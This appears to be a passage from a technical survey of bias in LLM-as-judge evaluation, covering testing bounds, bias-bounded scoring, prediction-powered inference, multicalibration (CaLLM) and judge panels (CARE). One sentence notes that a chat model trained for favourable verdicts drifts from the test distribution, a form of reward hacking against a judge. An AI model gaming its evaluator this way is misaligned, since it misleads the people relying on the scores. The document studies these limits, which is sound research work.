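The programs are also weaker judges. Huang and colleagues trained small reward models on the programs' verdicts, and these models scored 46% to 60% on RewardBench's reasoning questions. Reward models trained on a language model's verdicts scored 74% to 82%. On the difficult chat questions, however, the programs' verdicts gave better results for two of the three training sets.

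### From sampled cases to every case

Suppose that training succeeded perfectly and the judge J never changed its verdict after an irrelevant edit T in any of the n training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[J(x_i) \neq J(T_i x_i)\big] = 0.$$

Eliminating a bias requires the judge to ignore the irrelevant feature on every input, and a model can do this on all n examples but fail on the next one. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens. Almost any rewording therefore gives the model an input it has never seen. They suggest this helps explain why small changes in wording can shift a reward model's score so much.

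Testing a sample of inputs can't prove that a judge ignores a feature in every case. The order-invariant architectures come with a proof that the order of the answers has no effect, whatever text they contain. A program that never reads a feature is also certain to ignore it. For a trained judge, the only comparable option is to test every input, which is possible for a fixed list of answers but not for answers that nobody has written yet.

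Testing can still support a claim about how often the judge fails. If the judge makes no errors on n independent tests, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one verdict in 10,000 changes would therefore take about 30,000 tests without a failure. The best 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge in *J1* changed its verdict on more than one pair in four. The bound also applies only to answers drawn in the same way as those in the tests, and a chat model trained to get favorable verdicts from the judge will soon write answers unlike them.

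## What can be guaranteed while the bias remains?

Some researchers leave the judge unchanged and try to limit or correct the effect of its biases on the final scores. Individual verdicts may still be biased, but the scores or averages computed from them come with a guarantee.

### Limiting how far a score can move

In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) borrow an idea from differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics so that nobody can tell whether the data include a particular person. They want scores that hardly change when someone alters an answer in a way that shouldn't matter.

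They start with a batch of answers D and the list of scores f(D) that the judge gives them. A *neighbouring* batch D′ differs from D in one answer, which a generator has altered without changing its substance, for example by reformatting it. The judge's *root-mean-square sensitivity* is the typical distance between the two lists of scores:

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(D) - f(D')\rVert^2}.$$

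If the judge scores each answer separately, only one score changes, and Δ is the typical size of that change. Let M(D) be the scores that the method finally reports. The method guarantees that

$$\Pr\big[\lVert M(D) - M(D')\rVert > \tau\big] \le \delta,$$

where τ is the tolerance and δ the failure probability. To achieve this for d scores, the analyst does the following:

1. Score the batch, then score a sample of neighbouring batches and estimate Δ.
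2. If Δ is too large for the chosen τ and δ, shrink all the scores towards a central value until it is small enough.
3. Add normally distributed noise to every score, with a standard deviation σ of at most

$$\sigma_{\max} = \frac{\tau - \Delta\sqrt{2/\delta}}{\sqrt{2\big(d + 2\sqrt{d\ln(2/\delta)} + 2\ln(2/\delta)\big)}}.$$

Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. With a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01, the correlation between the new scores and the original rankings ranged from 61% to 99%, and it exceeded 80% for most combinations of judge and bias.

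### What the guarantee rests on

The formula for σ sets a *maximum* for the noise. In differential privacy the noise has a minimum, because more noise hides more. Here the guarantee concerns the distance between two noisy lists, and independent noise tends to push them further apart. An analyst who adds no noise at all still has a guarantee, from Markov's inequality:

$$\Pr\big[\lVert f(D) - f(D')\rVert > \tau\big] \le \frac{\Delta^2}{\tau^2}.$$

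With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, a judge without noise qualifies if its sensitivity is at most 0.05. With noise, its sensitivity must be below 0.5/√200, or about 0.035. The noise therefore makes the condition harder to meet without improving the bound.

A limit of 0.035 is very strict for a judge that gives whole-number scores. If each alteration either leaves the score alone or moves it by one point, fewer than one alteration in 800 may move it. Few judges are that stable, so the shrinking has to do the work. It replaces each score x with

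$$g(x) = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)\mu,$$

where μ is the central value and α is between 0 and 1. This multiplies the sensitivity by α, but it also multiplies every real difference by α. Suppose two answers score 8 and 6, and reformatting typically moves a score by one point. To meet the limit, α must be about 0.035, which reduces the gap between the answers to 0.07 and the effect of formatting to 0.035. The bias is still half as large as the gap. Recording people's heights in metres instead of centimetres makes the errors a hundred times smaller in the same sense.

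According to the paper's appendix, shrinking can satisfy any tolerance above zero. A judge that gave every answer the same score would satisfy every such tolerance.

The theorem is also hard to apply to one of the two biases in the experiments, which Feuer and colleagues call *schematic* bias. This is the part of a judge's overall score that its scores on the separate criteria don't explain. They measure it as √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation that a regression on the criteria explains. It is about 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Bringing these figures below 0.035 would mean shrinking the scores to less than 7% and 4% of their original spread, respectively. But the theorem doesn't cover these figures as it stands, because they come from a regression and not from comparing neighbouring batches.

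The correlations with the original rankings also provide little information about bias. Shrinking all scores by the same factor towards the same centre leaves every ranking unchanged, so any loss of correlation must come from the unnecessary noise or from treating some systems differently from others. If the original ranking was biased, a correlation of 99% means that the bias is still there. Feuer and colleagues give the example of OPT-125M, a tiny early language model that scored 0.12, and describe the apparent certainty of such extreme scores as false confidence caused by bias. But a very weak model should get a very low score, and shrinking would raise that score whether or not the judge was biased.

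Some of the reported values are inconsistent. The abstract and figures give the tolerance as 0.5, while the list of settings gives 0.05, which would require a sensitivity below 0.0035. For one judge, QwQ-32B, the correlation after controlling for formatting is reported as both 88% and 81%.

The guarantee also covers only the kinds of alteration the analyst has measured, and unknown ones whose effect is no larger. Covering several biases at once requires calibrating to the largest sensitivity, but the experiments used a root-mean-square average, which is smaller. Feuer and colleagues add that a small sample of neighbours may underestimate the true sensitivity, and suggest adding a safety margin.

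A more basic limitation is that neighbouring batches differ in only one answer. If a chatbot uses bold headings in all 500 answers and each score moves by 0.035, the whole list moves by 0.035 × √500, or about 0.8, which exceeds the tolerance. This is the case that matters on a leaderboard, because a chatbot that tends to use bold headings uses them throughout. The sensitivity found in the first step may be the most useful part of the method, since readers can use it to judge how large a difference between two scores must be to take seriously.

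### Correcting an average with trusted labels

Shrinking uses no human labels, so it can't distinguish bias from quality. A small set of trusted labels makes that distinction possible, at least for an average. The earlier work on length used anchor labels only to decide whether to apply a correction, but here they measure the judge's error directly.

Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions and the judge passes 80% of the answers. Experts check another 200 answers, of which the judge passes 82% and the experts 74%. The judge seems to be 8 points too lenient, so the corrected pass rate is 72%. This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI). With s for an expert's verdict, s̃ for the judge's, n answers that have both and N that have only the judge's, the estimate is

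$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde s_j).$$

If the experts check a random sample, the estimate is right on average whatever the judge's biases are, even unidentified ones. But the correction applies only to the system whose pass rate is being estimated. The judge may be 8 points too lenient with one chatbot and 3 points too strict with another, so each chatbot needs its own expert labels.

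Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) explain in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* why a high agreement rate can't replace these labels. A judge that agrees with experts 90% of the time can overrate one system by 10 points and underrate another by 10, which is enough to reverse a true difference of almost 20 points. A judge can even reverse a whole ranking if it marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own. A model then loses a mark each time it corrects one of the judge's mistakes, so among models that are right wherever the judge is right, the best one gets the lowest score.

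### Why the judge often saves less than half the labels

PPI still needs experts, so the practical question is how many labels the judge saves. Dorner and colleagues show that this depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the correction is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many labels. They prove that no other unbiased method can do better if it uses only the verdicts and chooses the labelled answers at random. Their main theorem is that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model is right. The judge is then worth at most twice the labels.

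If a model is right 90% of the time, estimating its accuracy to within 2 points with 95% confidence takes about 864 expert labels without a judge. The table shows how many labels are needed with different judges, per 1,000 answers of which 100 are wrong.

| Judge | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Agreement with experts | ρ² | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 864 |
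| Misses half the failures | 50 | 50 | 90% | 0.20 | 694 |
| Catches every failure | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0.44 | 480 |
| Makes few mistakes | 90 | 10 | 98% | 0.79 | 181 |

The first three judges are wrong on 100 answers, exactly as often as the model. The third makes the best possible use of its mistakes by catching all the failures and spending its errors on false alarms. But half of its flags are then false, so a flagged answer could as well be right as wrong, and only an expert can settle which. If f is the share of answers that are wrong, this best case gives

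$$\rho^2 = \frac{1-2f}{2(1-f)},$$

which is always below one half and approaches it as failures become rare. The last judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model and saves nearly four fifths of the labels.

Real judges saved less than the theorem allows. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. The gain rose when Llama 3.1 405B reported probabilities instead of plain verdicts, but it stayed below two for the strongest models.

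Dorner and colleagues also found gains below two when GPT-4 compared pairs of answers on MT-Bench, but the theorem doesn't explain that result well. In a pairwise test, the model's score is its win rate, and a good model may win only 60% of its comparisons. The theorem would then apply only to judges that agree with experts at most 60% of the time, but GPT-4 agreed with them on 85% of the votes that weren't ties. For a model that wins half its comparisons and a judge that errs equally in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. An agreement rate of 85% therefore gives a gain of 1.96, and 90% would give 2.8. The gain here was limited by GPT-4's agreement with the experts, and a better judge could exceed two.

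Gains may also exceed the theorem's limit when the judge has an easier task than the model, for example when it can compare the answer with a known solution. Experts could label more of the answers the judge is unsure about, but Dorner and colleagues found that sorting answers this way rarely raised the gain above two for leading models.

### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

Experts are needed mainly because the judge's error rates are unknown. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, treat these rates as quantities to estimate within limits. Let θ be the share of answers that are bad, TPR the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags answers at the rate

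$$\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\theta.$$

Anyone who knew a judge's TPR and FPR exactly could calculate θ from its verdicts alone. For example, if a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% flags 18% of answers, θ is 10%. The second row of the table has ρ² = 0.20. With that value, 200 labels and 10,000 further verdicts, the paper's formulas imply that the verdicts make the 200 labels as informative as about 250 if the error rates are unknown, and 2,200 if they are known. The factor-of-two limit is therefore a limit on how few labels it takes to learn a judge's errors.

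Nobody knows the rates exactly, and small errors in them can matter. If the analyst in this example assumes an FPR of 12% instead of 10%, the calculated θ is 7.7%, and collecting more verdicts won't correct it. Assuming a TPR of 92% instead of 90% has little effect, giving a θ of 9.8%. Shen and colleagues prove more generally that fixing the rates at wrong values leaves a lasting bias, and that errors in the FPR cause most of the bias when failures are rare.

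Their own method is a compromise. It finds the values of θ, TPR and FPR that make all the data most probable, but keeps each error rate within a 75% credible interval calculated from the labelled answers. For example, if the judge flagged 18 of the 20 answers that experts called bad, the TPR must lie between about 78% and 94%. This prevents extreme estimates when labels are scarce, and the interval narrows as more answers are labelled.

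On a set of toxic comments and a set of unsafe chatbot answers, the limits lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly as much as 10% more labels would. Estimating the rates separately for different levels of the judge's confidence lowered the error by up to about 30% compared with the best existing method, and helped most where labels were fewest.

The method no longer guarantees an unbiased estimate. Each 75% interval misses the true rate about a quarter of the time, so both intervals are correct only a little more than half the time. The limits stabilise the estimate but add no new information about the judge, because they come from the same labels as the rest of the calculation. The published theorems also cover fixed values rather than intervals of this kind. Limits from an earlier project would add information, but they could be badly wrong because a judge's errors change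 with the task and the system it is grading.

### Correcting many groups at once

A judge can be right on average and still make errors that cancel out. *Multicalibration* requires the judge to be right on average within every group of answers in a given collection. It is a precise version of the third meaning of removal in the opening section, which is agreement with a reference standard on every group.

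A judge is *calibrated* if, among the pairs where it is 70% confident in the first answer, people choose that answer 70% of the time. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) defines a bias as a failure of calibration within a group. If g marks the pairs in the group, f is the judge's confidence and Y is 1 when people prefer the first answer, the bias is

$$\text{bias}_g = \max_I \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y - f \mid g = 1,\ f \in I\,\big]\Big|,$$

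where each I is a band of confidence, such as 70% to 80%. Suppose a judge is on average 75% confident in the first answer on pairs in that band where the first answer is longer, but people prefer it only 60% of the time. Its length bias there is 15 points.

The CaLLM method corrects the judge's confidence after the judge has given it. A language model turns each of the two answers into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the answer's content and style. The method subtracts one embedding from the other and compresses the result to between 4 and 32 numbers. An existing algorithm, MCGrad, then uses these numbers and the judge's confidence to find groups of comparisons where the confidence is consistently too high or too low compared with human labels, and adjusts it for those groups.

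The main theorem limits the bias in any group, even one that nobody named in advance, provided that the embedding captures enough of either the group or the judge's errors. If it captures neither, the bias can survive. Suppose that formal and informal pairs are equally common, that people prefer the first answer in 70% of formal pairs and 30% of informal ones, and that the judge always gives the first answer a 50% chance of being preferred. The judge is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 20 percentage points in each group, and the algorithm finds no error to correct if the embedding can't distinguish formal from informal text. Telling the algorithm which pairs are formal leaves only the error within the algorithm's tolerance. Other things equal, the limit on bias is ten times looser for a group that is a hundred times rarer.

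The experiments used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge on five datasets. They used four fifths of each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing. The table shows the remaining error for position, where zero means perfect calibration.

| Dataset | Labelled pairs for calibration | Error, groups not named | Error, groups named |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety questions) | about 59,000 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
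| Chatbot Arena | about 43,000 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| PPE (user votes) | about 8,200 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| RewardBench | about 2,400 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| MT-Bench | about 570 | 13.4 | 12.5 |

When no groups were named, CaLLM reduced the error by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The other methods, which included judging both orders and correcting for length, reduced it by at most 36%, 22% and 31% respectively. Naming the groups lowered the length error by about another third. Part of the increase down the table is due to chance, because this measure is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated judge, and more so on a small test set.

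The paper reports no strong evidence of remaining miscalibration in 12 of 14 tests, or in any of the 14 once the groups are named. But it counts evidence as strong only when the p-value is below about 0.00001, so a judge could clearly fail an ordinary significance test and still pass this one.

The corrected judge was also about 4.6 points more accurate on average. A correction changes the verdict only when it moves the confidence across 50%. For example, a correction might raise the confidence in the first answer from 45% to 60% on 100 pairs. If the new figure is right, the verdict is now correct on 60 of those pairs instead of 40. Some of this gain probably has little to do with bias, because the algorithm can also use the tens of thousands of human votes and the embedding of every answer to learn what these particular voters like.

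It also learns their tastes, such as any preference for longer answers. The guarantee holds only for answers like those in the calibration data, and it doesn't cover individual verdicts. It can hold even if swapping the order of two answers changes the verdict, as long as the errors average out within each group.

### Panels of judges and the errors they share

Someone without labels might hope that many judges would correct one another. Averaging does remove errors that are independent. Suppose each judge's score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and all the judges share another error of the same size, such as a liking for long answers. The typical error of the average of p judges is

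$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{p}}.$$

Suppose judges share a bias of 1 point and each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The root-mean-square error of their average score is 1.41 points for one judge, 1.05 for ten and 1.005 for a hundred, and no number of judges brings it below 1. Majority voting can be less accurate than a single judge. On a set of questions where a shared bias leaves each judge only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 11 otherwise independent judges is right 25% of the time. UDA, which pulls judges towards their consensus, keeps whatever error the consensus contains.

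Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from such shared errors using the scores alone. They assume that a few hidden factors influence many judges at once. One of these is quality, and the others are confounders such as length or style. In the version for numerical scores, they calculate the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix, which shows which judges still move together after accounting for the rest. They then split this matrix Θ into two parts:

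$$\Theta = S - L.$$

S is mostly zeros and describes direct links between particular judges, such as two models from the same family. L describes the hidden factors. CARE assumes the strongest factor in L is quality and weights the judges by how strongly they respond to it. A second version, for yes-or-no quality, divides the judges into three groups that should be independent once the hidden factors are fixed, and works out the factors from how the groups vary together.

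The scores alone can't show which factor is quality. CARE's rule picks the right factor if quality causes more shared variation than any confounder. If the answers differ little in quality but a lot in length, and the judges all favor longer answers, the rule will pick length. The mathematics also assumes that the hidden factors are unrelated to one another, but longer answers are often better. The remedy is the same as for the earlier identifiability problem. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to pick the right factor when the rule is in doubt.

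The tests of CARE used 11 to 20 small open models as judges. The first version of CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical ratings. The headline figure of 26.8% less error compares it with majority voting on one dataset, where simple averaging was already much better than voting. Compared with the best alternative on each dataset, it reduced error by about 3% to 25%.

Of six datasets with two possible verdicts, the second version beat every alternative on five, while the first version lost to the best alternative on four. On one dataset, the first version's accuracy was only 54.3%, compared with 63.4% for simple averaging. A user without labels could not tell which version to trust. Even the best results can be modest. On Chatbot Arena votes, CARE raised accuracy from 55.1% to 58.0%.

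A direct test of bias used answers that GPT-4 had altered without changing their meaning. Adding emojis or formatting moved the judges' average score by 0.51 points on a ten-point scale and CARE's combined score by 0.38. Adding a fake citation moved the average by 0.33 and CARE's score by 0.23.
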